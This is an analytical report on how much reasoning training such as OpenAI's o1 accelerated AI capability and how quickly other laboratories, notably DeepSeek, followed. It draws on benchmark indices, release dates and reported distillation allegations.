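On Amodei's scale of compute multipliers, a tenfold gain is the largest and rarest kind. Epoch AI thinks the gain from reasoning training was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer or from mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The comparison with mixture of experts is fairly safe, since Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits that design with a factor of two or three. The comparison with the transformer depends on model size, because the transformer's advantage over earlier networks grows as models get larger.

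Epoch also considers the gain similar in size to those from many earlier techniques for improving a model after pretraining. Most of those techniques helped on a narrower set of tests, so the tenfold size of the gain was less unusual than the range of tasks it covered.

Converting the factor into time requires a rate of ordinary progress. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given score by a factor of *r* each year, a tenfold gain equals log 10 / log *r* years of ordinary progress.

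| Yearly factor | Basis | Value of a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Byrnes on the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer | 8.8 years |
| 1.68 | A 2020 paper by Amodei's team | 4.4 years |
| 3 | Close to an Epoch AI estimate that the compute required halves about every eight months | 2.1 years |
| 4 | Amodei's guess in January 2025 | 1.7 years |
| 6 | A hypothetical faster rate | 1.3 years |

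Most of these values are far below the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts found to be rare across technologies. Only Byrnes's rate puts reasoning training close to ten years, but he gives that rate as an upper limit on one kind of progress and would reject the conversion.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that the threefold rate counts gains from scaling up an old idea as new progress. Suppose the transformer's advantage was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. A developer who adopted it in 2018 and then changed nothing but scale would appear to have improved their methods tenfold by 2025. If Byrnes is right, ordinary progress was slower than it looked, and reasoning training stands out more.

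Developers also use more training compute every year, so a tenfold gain represents less time when measured against all progress than against progress in methods alone. If compute grew fourfold a year and methods improved threefold, the combined gain would be twelvefold a year, and a tenfold gain would represent about eleven months of progress. This combined rate is the relevant comparison when looking for a jump in the scores of the best models.

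### The step on the Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI says it estimates the difficulty of each test from the results of models that took several tests, and gives more weight to the most informative tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

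These are the scores in the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The best score rose by 3.8 points in the fifteen months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Twelve weeks later, o1-preview scored 5.8 points higher. The smaller o1-mini, released the same day, scored slightly higher than o1-preview, and the full o1 added another six points in December. No later record in these data beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points. However, the size of a gain depends partly on how long the previous record had stood. The Decoder reports that the leader on the index changed 17 times after February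 2024, and such frequent changes leave less room for large gains.

Epoch AI scores GPT-3.5 at 118.6 and GPT-4 at 125.8 in an edition of the index that covers older models. The 7.2-point gap is at least as large as either of the steps in late 2024, though it took a year and the older scores are very uncertain. Altman attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to a hundred little things. If he was right, many small ideas can add up to as large a step as reasoning training brought, so we can't infer from the index how many ideas produced a step.

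o1-preview was also less of an outlier than its launch suggested. Epoch AI fitted a line to the record-setting models without reasoning training, and this line stood at about 132.6 on the day o1-preview came out. o1-preview was 3.2 points above it, which is half a year of progress at the line's slope of 6.4 points a year. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next model on that trend ran from about 127 to 138 at the time, so it includes both o1-preview and o1-mini. The first model clearly outside the interval was the full o1, three months later.

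A model without reasoning training had nearly caught up in the meantime. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3 on the index, only 1.5 points below o1-preview. It did better than o1-preview on a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that a model completes half the time. The data published by Epoch AI give these values for models from 2024:

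| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November) | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview (September) | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 30 minutes |
| o1 (December) | 39 minutes |

o1-preview's time horizon was 2.4 times GPT-4o's but only slightly longer than that of the June Claude, a difference well within the margin of error. Much of the jump therefore took OpenAI's models from behind Anthropic's to roughly level with them, at least on the mostly technical tasks that METR uses. A comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, like the one behind the ninefold estimate, measures what the new method did for OpenAI. It can easily exaggerate how far the method moved the best available system.

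### Whether progress sped up

The pace of new records increased after the first step, and this was a larger change than the step itself. From September 2024 to June 2026, the best reasoning models gained about 14 points a year on the index, more than twice the rate of the earlier trend.

In an earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI also found a faster pace but dated the change to 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It fitted two connected straight lines, with slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date where they meet ends on 19 August 2024, which is also before o1-preview. Taken at face value, these dates mean that progress sped up before anyone outside the laboratories could use a reasoning model.

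The early date may come from the method, because a continuous fit uses two lines that have to meet and so cannot represent a jump. If scores jump in September and then rise faster, the steeper line has to start earlier to be high enough by September. The two lines in the later analysis did not have to meet, and if extended backwards they cross in early February 2024. A jump in September could therefore easily make a continuous fit show a change of pace in April.

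The most careful test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which examines four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined mathematics score, and the WeirdML V2 test. For each measure, the researchers tried eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added the next data point and repeated. This guards against choosing a curve that fits the past closely but predicts badly.

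Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictor was one line for reasoning models and a separate line for the others. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But on any one measure, some smoothly accelerating curves with no jump also predicted well. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up in a single step.

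WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

Epoch adds that "reasoning" covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. The timing alone cannot show how much each contributed.

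On the day o1-preview came out, the fitted line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of earlier progress. By June 2026 the gap had grown to about 18 points, assuming the older trend would have continued unchanged. The first jump accounts for only about a quarter of that gap. The rest came from faster improvement afterwards, when several laboratories were refining the method and spending more on it. The original idea looks like a very large insight if it gets credit for all of this, but like a moderate one followed by a lot of granular progress if the later work is credited separately.

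### Where the gains were large and small

The most widely used tests probably make the gains from reasoning training look broader than they were. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that this training had greatly improved performance on "certain select, objectively measurable tasks", such as mathematics and coding competitions, and on similar kinds of reasoning. Developers also find it easiest to build tests for these tasks. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch's 2026 study come mostly from mathematics and programming, so they are weak evidence about progress on other tasks.

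Epoch AI compared pairs of models across all the tests in its database and found that reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests. On most of the others, the gain was more than five percentage points. The estimated compute-equivalent gain also varied by test, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking time, it was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

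Reasoning models showed hardly any advantage in writing coherent and engaging fiction, or on GeoBench, where a model guesses a photograph's location. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview in personal writing and in editing text. If no amount of thinking helps with a task, the compute-equivalent gain on that task is 1, however good the model is at mathematics.

Some answers are much easier to check than others, which explains much of this pattern. An Epoch AI essay notes that a robot may need several minutes to try loading a dishwasher once, while a program can check huge numbers of mathematical answers in that time. The essay also gives video editing as an example of a computer task that is harder to train for. Manuals explain how to use the software, but little text explains what makes each cut good, and the feedback needed to judge a cut is hard to get. Reasoning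 training works best when pretraining has supplied the relevant knowledge and answers are easy to check.

But how easy answers are to check only partly predicts how much reasoning helps. A program can score answers on WeirdML V2, yet progress on it did not accelerate. Reasoning models did better on some tests with images and on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions. o1 beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, even though GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model without reasoning training, had probably used more training compute. Epoch AI concluded that it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a particular test.

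This unevenness weakens the analogy with a runaway lead. In Hanson's scenario, the decisive insight improves mental abilities in general, including the ability to find the next insight. When Epoch made its comparison in August 2025, reasoning training had improved results on a wide range of tests, but the largest gains were in a few fields. Still, one of those fields is programming, which matters more than most for building better AI.

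### Smooth curves and sudden rises

OpenAI's graphs for o1 show accuracy rising smoothly with compute. This is compatible with a jump because the graphs plot accuracy against the logarithm of compute, and companies can increase their spending on a new method very quickly.

A company that has spent only $100,000 on reinforcement learning can increase that spending a hundredfold within months, using chips it already owns, but the next hundredfold increase takes much longer. Each hundredfold increase raises scores by the same amount, so a graph of scores over time rises steeply at first and then flattens. Pretraining was already too expensive in 2024 for a company to increase it a hundredfold in a few months. According to Epoch AI, leading laboratories often spent tens of millions of dollars to pretrain a single model.

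The scoring of tests can make a smooth improvement look even more sudden. In the model that Epoch used to build its mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take *a* as 1 and let ability rise steadily from −1.5 to 1.5. On a question of difficulty 0, the chance of success goes from 18% to 82%. On a very easy question, with difficulty −6, it goes only from 98.9% to 99.9%, and on a very hard one, with difficulty 6, from 0.1% to 1.1%.

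R1-Zero's rise on the AIME, from 15.6% to 77.9%, is nearly as large as the rise on the middle question. The AIME happened to be the right difficulty to show the improvement. A test for younger students would have shown almost none because the base model already solved most of the problems, and a set of research problems would have shown almost none because both models failed nearly all of them. An index of many tests reduces this effect, which is one reason o1-preview looks more ordinary on such an index than on contest mathematics.

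If low early spending were the whole explanation, progress should have slowed as reinforcement learning became expensive. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were working to raise their spending on it to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Epoch AI's index data show no slowdown through June 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June were both slightly above the straight line fitted to reasoning models. Either spending was still growing fast enough to sustain the pace, or further improvements in method had compensated for the shortfall.

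## How long other laboratories took to follow

OpenAI was the only company with a public reasoning model for 69 days, until DeepSeek put a preview of its own online. At least six other companies released reasoning models within about nine months of o1-preview. But a preview is not always as good as the model it follows, and OpenAI had been working on its method long before outsiders knew about it. DeepSeek's lag ranges from five weeks to fourteen months, depending on how one measures it.

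### The releases

The public lag is the time from the leader's public release to a rival's comparable release. This table counts from the day OpenAI released o1-preview:

| Date | Model | Developer | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | – |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 days |
| 27 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 76 days |
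| 5 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 84 days |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 days |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 130 days |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | about 5 months |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | about 5 months |
| 5 March 2025 | QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 174 days |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 194 days |
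| June 2025 | Magistral | Mistral | about 9 months |

Google's change log, which Apidog's *Google Gemini API* reproduces, dates Flash Thinking to 19 December. Alibaba's model card, Qwen's *QwQ 32B Preview* (2024), gives only the month, but Willison's *QwQ* (2024) linked to the model on 27 November.

The first models to follow o1 were weaker than their release dates suggest. DeepSeek claimed o1-preview-level performance for R1-Lite-Preview on only two tests, AIME and MATH. It offered the model on its chat site and promised to release the weights soon. Alibaba's preview sometimes switched languages or got stuck in loops, and according to The Decoder, it also struggled with tasks that need common sense. Google called its December model experimental. A month later, it said an updated version was less likely to give answers that contradicted its chain of thought, according to 9to5Google (2025).

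OpenAI also started with a preview, o1-preview, and released the full o1 model 84 days later. DeepSeek took 61 days to go from its preview to R1, Google took 96 to go from Flash Thinking to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Alibaba took 98 to go from its preview to QwQ-32B. Comparing a rival's preview with OpenAI's finished model, or the reverse, can therefore change the measured lag by two or three months.

### What counts as matching o1

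On 12 September OpenAI published scores for o1-preview and the unreleased o1, which were far apart in mathematics. The table compares them with the two strongest models that followed in January 2025, among those for which this report gives the developers' scores on both tests. All the scores are self-reported.

| Model | Public release | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 44.6 | 73.3 |
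| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, updated | 21 January 2025 | 73.3 | 74.2 |

After 130 days, DeepSeek had overtaken o1 on the AIME but had not yet caught up with o1-preview on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Google's updated model was about a point behind o1 on the AIME and a point ahead of o1-preview on GPQA Diamond.

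Differences this small may mean little, because scores depend heavily on how a model is tested. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* lists the model at 50% on GPQA Diamond, 23 points below OpenAI's own figure. To match o1-preview, a rival would have needed about 73% if it tested its model the way OpenAI did, but only 50% if it used Epoch's method.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepSeek Is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* (2025) counts from the release of the full o1 on 5 December and describes R1 as about a month behind, though the exact gap is 46 days. In its paper, which VentureBeat quotes, DeepSeek claims parity with the 17 December version of o1, and counting from that date gives 34 days.

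Both figures understate OpenAI's lead. OpenAI published o1's scores in September, so it had reached that level by then, regardless of what it had released to the public. Rivals also knew from September what score to aim for. The better measure of OpenAI's lead in ability is 130 days, but this is a minimum, because OpenAI may have obtained those scores some time before publishing them.

R1 still left DeepSeek behind OpenAI. The models the two companies had on sale on 20 January were nearly level, but in December 2024 OpenAI had announced o3, which was much better than o1 but not yet released. In an early comparison by Epoch AI, which included OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, the best American models were ahead of the best from other countries on GPQA Diamond and on a set of hard competition problems.

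### The internal lag

The internal lag is the time from the leader's private discovery to a rival's working version. It can be worked out from the public lag if one knows how long each company kept its version to itself:

internal lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release.

DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Press reports about Q* indicate that OpenAI had something that worked by November 2023, nearly ten months before o1-preview and about fourteen months before R1. DeepSeek also had something that worked before it released R1, so the internal lag should be counted to that earlier date.

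| When DeepSeek had a working version | Evidence | Internal lag |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Release of R1 | 14 months |
| 20 November 2024 | Release of R1-Lite-Preview | 12 months |
| Before 12 September 2024 | Possible date of its experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B | under 10 months |

The fourteen-month figure also compares an early model that could reportedly do grade-school mathematics with a finished product that could do contest mathematics. The last row is a fairer comparison because it compares two early successes, but it depends on an ambiguous sentence in DeepSeek's paper. But if OpenAI got its method working in the middle of 2023, earlier than the table assumes, every figure in the table would grow by about five months.

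How long the other companies took to follow is almost entirely unknown. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic was among the companies that had found large gains from this kind of training, so Anthropic had a working version at least some weeks before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google's start is even harder to date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to the January update by saying that his company had been "pioneering these types of planning systems for over a decade", beginning with AlphaGo. That may be true of planning systems in general, but it doesn't establish when Google first trained a language model this way.

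The release dates hint that some rivals had started before September. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) supposes that a company which instantly understood a competitor's new method would still need about three months for a training run. On that assumption, a company that began on 12 September would have had nothing to release before mid-December, but DeepSeek and Alibaba both released previews in November. Either they had begun earlier or their training runs were much shorter than three months, which is possible because they were adding a stage to existing models.

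### The laboratories that took longer

A list of the companies that followed o1-preview makes following look easy because it leaves out those that tried and failed. One way to avoid this is to choose companies by what they could do before o1-preview and then check how long each one took to follow.

In tests by Epoch AI, GPT-4o scored 49% on GPQA Diamond. By the end of September 2024, four other American and European companies had a model without reasoning training that did at least as well:

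| Company | Model | GPQA Diamond (%) | First reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58 | 98 days after o1-preview |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56 | about 5 months |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 51 | more than 9 months |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 49 | about 9 months |

Of the four companies, only Google had released a reasoning model by the time R1 came out. Their median delay was about seven months, more than three times DeepSeek's 69 days. DeepSeek's best model in the same data scored 43%, too low to make this list. So a company's position on this test in the summer of 2024 was a poor guide to how soon it would follow.

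Meta is the clearest case of a rich laboratory that fell behind. None of the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 was a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, Meta then reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, for a model whose weights it would not publish. Meta had still not released its next generation of models in early April 2026, almost nineteen months after o1-preview. These events do not show that reasoning training delayed Meta, and its base models may have been the larger problem.

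Some attempts must have left no record. DeepSeek described its failed experiments in a paper about a success, and a company with only failures would have had little reason to publish them.

The gap between the median and the fastest follower is about what one should expect when many companies try at once. Suppose ten rivals work independently, each with the same chance of succeeding in any month, and each takes twelve months on average. The first will succeed after an average of 12/10 = 1.2 months, and the last after about 35. With only two such rivals, the average wait for the first would be six months. A short wait for the first follower can therefore mean that the method is easy to copy, or just that many capable people are trying.

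### Other lags in AI

By the usual estimate, GPT-4 led for about a year, from March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. By comparison, o1's lead of 130 days was short.

But GPT-4's lead also depends on the measure. In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, Claude 2 scored 35% in July 2023, while the June version of GPT-4 scored 33%. With margins of error of about three points, the two were tied, and neither was far above the 25% expected from random guessing. OpenAI's improved GPT-4 Turbo scored 43% in November 2023, and Claude 3 Opus passed it 119 days later with 48%. On this test, GPT-4 Turbo's lead lasted about as long as o1's lead on the AIME. The year-long figure rests on a broader judgment of the two models, and nobody has compared o1 with its followers in quite the same way.

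AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a comparison from outside language models. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little about how it worked. The team had far less money than DeepMind and did not fully match its result, so the case resembles R1-Lite-Preview, which took about a third as long, more than R1.

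DeepSeek's base model is perhaps the best comparison, because the same laboratory was catching up in both cases. Amodei judged DeepSeek-V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. If he was right, DeepSeek was further behind in ordinary pretraining than in reasoning, where R1 was about four months behind o1's published scores. This fits his view that laboratories' leads shrink in the early stage of a new kind of training, though he had a commercial and political interest in the comparison.

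For later models, Epoch AI has estimated how far the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best models of any kind. The average lag was about three months in data up to October 2025 and has been about four months since January 2026. This average hides large swings, because the lag grows daily until a follower releases a model, and then drops. Shortly before R1, o1 led the best open-weight model, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests. In DeepSeek's comparison, R1 trailed the December version of o1 by only about four points.

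The 130 days between o1-preview and R1 look ordinary compared with these cases. They are close to the later average lag for open-weight models, most of which involved no new method as important as reasoning training. The internal lag of ten to fourteen months can't be compared well with the other figures, which are measured from public releases or based on the age of a model.

### Amodei's forecast

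In January 2025 Amodei expected the "crossover point", a period when several companies could make good reasoning models, to end soon. He gave no date and did not define "good", so whether he was right depends on how one interprets his prediction.

Amodei probably did not mean "as good as R1" by a good model, since he expected many companies to reach R1's quality cheaply. By that standard, his prediction failed at once. Anthropic and xAI both released reasoning models the next month. Five weeks after Amodei's essay, Alibaba claimed that its new model was comparable to R1 with about a twentieth of the parameters (announcement quoted in Willison 2025, *QwQ-32B*). Epoch AI ranks o1-preview second of the 71 models it was tracking when o1-preview was released, and 151st of the 247 it has tracked since.

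If he meant models close to the best available, which is the more plausible reading, the followers should have fallen further behind as spending rose. They have, but not by much. The lag of open-weight models grew by about a month, which could come from the timing of a few releases or from companies changing their policy on publishing weights, as Meta and Alibaba have both shown signs of doing.

The gap in ability grew more than the lag in time. Before reasoning models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 6.4 points a year, so a follower four months behind trailed by about 2.1 points. With reasoning models, scores rose 14 points a year, so the same four months corresponds to about 4.7 points. Followers' models would therefore be noticeably further from the best, as Amodei expected, but because everyone was improving faster, not because the cost had driven companies out.

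His mechanism may not have been fairly tested yet. It requires the richest companies to outspend the others by a growing margin, and Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that the overall gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies had changed little by April 2026. Epoch AI gives this as the reason the gap in ability had not changed much either. It expects the computing gap to widen as American companies finish data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and it quotes Tang Jie, the chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap between the two countries' AI may already be widening.

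The lead did pass between companies that could afford the spending. In March, Kavukcuoglu (2025) claimed in *Gemini 2.5* that Google's new model led on common tests by meaningful margins. It also came first on LMArena, a site where users vote on answers. OpenAI had not yet released o3, so Google led among publicly available models but may not have been ahead of what OpenAI had internally. This fits Amodei's expectation that a few rich companies would stay competitive, although Meta's difficulties show that money alone was not enough.

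DeepSeek also remained competitive, but its next generation took longer. It released V3 less than eight months after V2, then took sixteen months to release a preview of V4, on 24 April 2026, with several updates to V3 and R1 in between. Companies choose their own version numbers, so the longer interval is only weak evidence that rising costs had begun to slow DeepSeek down.

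## Why they could follow so soon

Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, an essay from early 2025, tries to explain how a small company like DeepSeek could make a language model reason within months of OpenAI, when nobody had done it before OpenAI. It concludes that several causes must have combined. Rivals may already have been working on the method, and OpenAI's announcement gave them hints. Researchers who changed jobs may have taken the idea with them. DeepSeek may have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and the new training was cheap. Some of these causes would have helped rivals even if OpenAI had released nothing.

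### Work already under way

Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, so neither company could have learned the method from the other's paper. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the AIME, about two points below R1, and that Moonshot, like DeepSeek, had used a simplified form of reinforcement learning. iFlytek, another Chinese company, had released a reasoning model five days before R1.

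This coincidence is weaker evidence of independent discovery than it looks. Three companies on separate timetables would be unlikely to finish within a week of each other, but the timing is less surprising if all three sped up when o1-preview came out in September. They may also have been rushing to release before the Chinese New Year, which Mercer and colleagues mention as one possible reason for the timing. The releases show that several teams could finish without each other's help, but OpenAI's work may have helped them start.

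DeepSeek's earlier work is better evidence. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Second Thoughts that training language models to reason by reinforcement learning had been a clear direction for some time, and that DeepSeek's 2024 papers show the company pursuing it. DeepSeek also released V3 less than a month before R1. The base model must have been ready somewhat earlier, but that still left little time to train R1-Zero and then take R1 through four stages, so DeepSeek probably already had most of the software, problems and graders. Second Thoughts guesses that DeepSeek did not start serious work until after OpenAI's announcement in September. Both accounts could be true if a small research project became a large one at that point.

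The evidence about Google and Anthropic is mostly second-hand, apart from brief claims by Hassabis and Amodei. Hendrycks thought it safe to assume that almost everyone had an internal model about as good as o1, partly because Google's Flash Thinking looked like a smaller copy of an unreleased model. The policy writer Dean Ball passed on a rumor that Google and Anthropic both had models at least as good as o3. "Almost everyone" was probably too strong, because press reports from the same weeks say Meta's researchers set up "war rooms" to dissect DeepSeek's models.

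Without earlier work, DeepSeek could hardly have put a preview online after 69 days. Mistral's nine months may be closer to the time a capable company needs when it starts late, though Mistral may have been slow for other reasons.

### What OpenAI gave away

In its announcement, OpenAI named the method and called the training process "highly data-efficient", which suggested that a rival would not need an enormous set of problems. DeepSeek later used fewer than 90,000 reasoning problems. OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought, which made them hard to copy, but rivals still knew roughly how OpenAI had produced them.

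The most valuable hint was that the method worked at all. Suppose a laboratory thinks the method has a 10% chance of succeeding, an attempt costs $10 million, and success would be worth $50 million. On average the attempt loses $5 million, so the laboratory uses its chips for something else. Then a competitor shows that the method works, and the laboratory raises its estimate to 90%. The same attempt now gains $35 million on average, although the method is no easier.

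Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the idea that runners found it easier to run a mile in under four minutes once someone had done it. Hendrycks thinks OpenAI's proof of concept "did most of the heavy lifting", because it led companies to set up dedicated replication teams. Altman similarly wrote that it is relatively easy to copy something "that you know works". He had an interest in making DeepSeek's achievement look small, but Hendrycks, who was not speaking for a competitor of DeepSeek's, reached much the same conclusion.

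Even with the hints, researchers could easily guess wrong. On 8 January 2025, almost four months after o1-preview, another group published a method called rStar-Math. A team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology later got comparable results with a much simpler method, and noted that rStar-Math had used over 50 times as much data and more complicated components.

If OpenAI had released o1 without explaining it, rivals would not have been told which method it used, but they would still have had proof that the method worked. Anyone who used the model could see that it spent a long time on hard problems and then solved them.

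### People who changed jobs

A researcher can take an idea to a competitor long before the public hears of it. In Latent Space's interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown recalls a colleague who left OpenAI for a competing lab after OpenAI had discovered the method but before it announced o1. The colleague later told Brown that they had thought OpenAI was overrating the method, and that they changed their mind when o1 was announced and they saw how their new coworkers reacted. According to Brown, the lab then "pivoted the whole research agenda" to focus on it.

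So at least one rival apparently changed course only after the release, though it already employed somebody who knew about the method. Brown doesn't name the person or the laboratory, or say how much the person told their new employer, which a confidentiality agreement may have limited. He also works for OpenAI, and the story makes the company's judgment look good. But he says OpenAI's own staff still disagreed about how much to invest after he had seen what he calls "very conclusive signs of life" by October or November 2023. If people who could see the results were unsure, a new employee's description was unlikely to persuade a rival.

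Ideas can also spread without anyone changing jobs. Hendrycks suspects that insights slowly leaked through conversations at San Francisco parties, including warnings about dead ends such as tree search. If so, that warning seems not to have reached DeepSeek in time, because DeepSeek tried tree search and gave it up.

The best-documented moves came later. By the summer of 2025, Meta had hired five of the 21 researchers whom TechCrunch calls foundational to o1, offering some recruits more than $100 million. Meta did not release its next generation of models until at least the following April, so hiring even a large share of the original team did not bring quick results.

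There is no evidence that anyone from OpenAI helped DeepSeek, and pay gives researchers a reason to move from DeepSeek to OpenAI instead. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. R1 would probably have come out at about the same time even if nobody had changed jobs.

### Training on another company's outputs

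On 29 January 2025 OpenAI said that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". The White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency claimed there was "substantial evidence" of it. Nobody had confirmed the allegation when Mercer and colleagues wrote their analysis in February.

DeepSeek answered in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. It says it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding any synthetic data. It concedes that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It denies deliberately including OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining. Outsiders cannot check these claims because DeepSeek has not published its training data.

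The reply covers only pretraining. DeepSeek also trained R1 on about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and took some of these examples from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. If any of them came from OpenAI's models, they may have improved R1 as a general assistant, but they would not explain its ability in mathematics, because R1-Zero did almost as well on the AIME without this training.

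Copying o1's reasoning would have been harder, because customers could not see it. Second Thoughts mentions a rumor, with some circumstantial evidence, that DeepSeek had obtained the hidden chains of thought anyway, but calls it unsubstantiated. The best argument against the rumor is that R1-Zero developed long chains of thought without fine-tuning on anyone's examples.

But distillation could have reduced the compute needed to train V3. Epoch AI estimates, from evidence it admits is patchy, that deliberate distillation can cut a company's compute needs by a factor of several. Suppose OpenAI's answers cut V3's pretraining compute by a factor of three, which is a high estimate for text picked up by accident. Without them, pretraining would have taken six months on the same chips instead of the reported two, and R1 would have come out about four months later.

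A year later, Anthropic made a more specific allegation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, but acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had publicly responded by the time it published its article.

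DeepSeek's share of this distillation was small. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026), a secondary summary, lists more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. DeepSeek's exchanges were aimed at reasoning data. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek would have got about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with the roughly 4 billion it used to distill R1 into smaller models. That is enough to be useful, since the *s1* project changed a model's behavior with 1,000 examples.

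Even if Anthropic's allegation is true, it explains little about how DeepSeek made R1. Anthropic released its first reasoning model a month after R1, so Claude's long chains of thought were not available to copy. The allegation is more relevant to how followers keep up. Epoch AI doubts that distillation is enough even to keep up, because a company still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well across many kinds of task.

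### The cost of the new training

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and o1 about 4 × 10^25, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. Most of this tenfold difference comes from the base models, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek found a way to teach reasoning with less compute. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the later training added relatively little, and most of R1's total went into pretraining its base model, V3.

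The reinforcement learning for R1 took about 1.6% of the estimated training compute for GPT-4o. A company with enough compute to train GPT-4o could have run this stage about sixty times. If the stage had taken as much compute as all of GPT-4o's training, DeepSeek would have needed about two years on the chips that reportedly pretrained V3 in two months. The low compute requirement was therefore close to necessary for R1 to appear when it did.

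Followers also avoid much of the cost of failed research. Second Thoughts cites an estimate that R1 cost between a few million and $10 million once V3 existed, and puts OpenAI's spending over the years that led to o1 at hundreds of millions. Both figures are guesses, but R1 plausibly did cost less, because AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and a follower who knows which approach works can skip many of them. Followers still have to run some, and Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

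We also can't infer from the cost of R1's training run how much DeepSeek could spend on experiments. According to unconfirmed reports, DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, more than 25 times the computing capacity it claimed to have used. If the reports are true, the final run was still cheap, but DeepSeek could run many more experiments beforehand than its published figures suggest.

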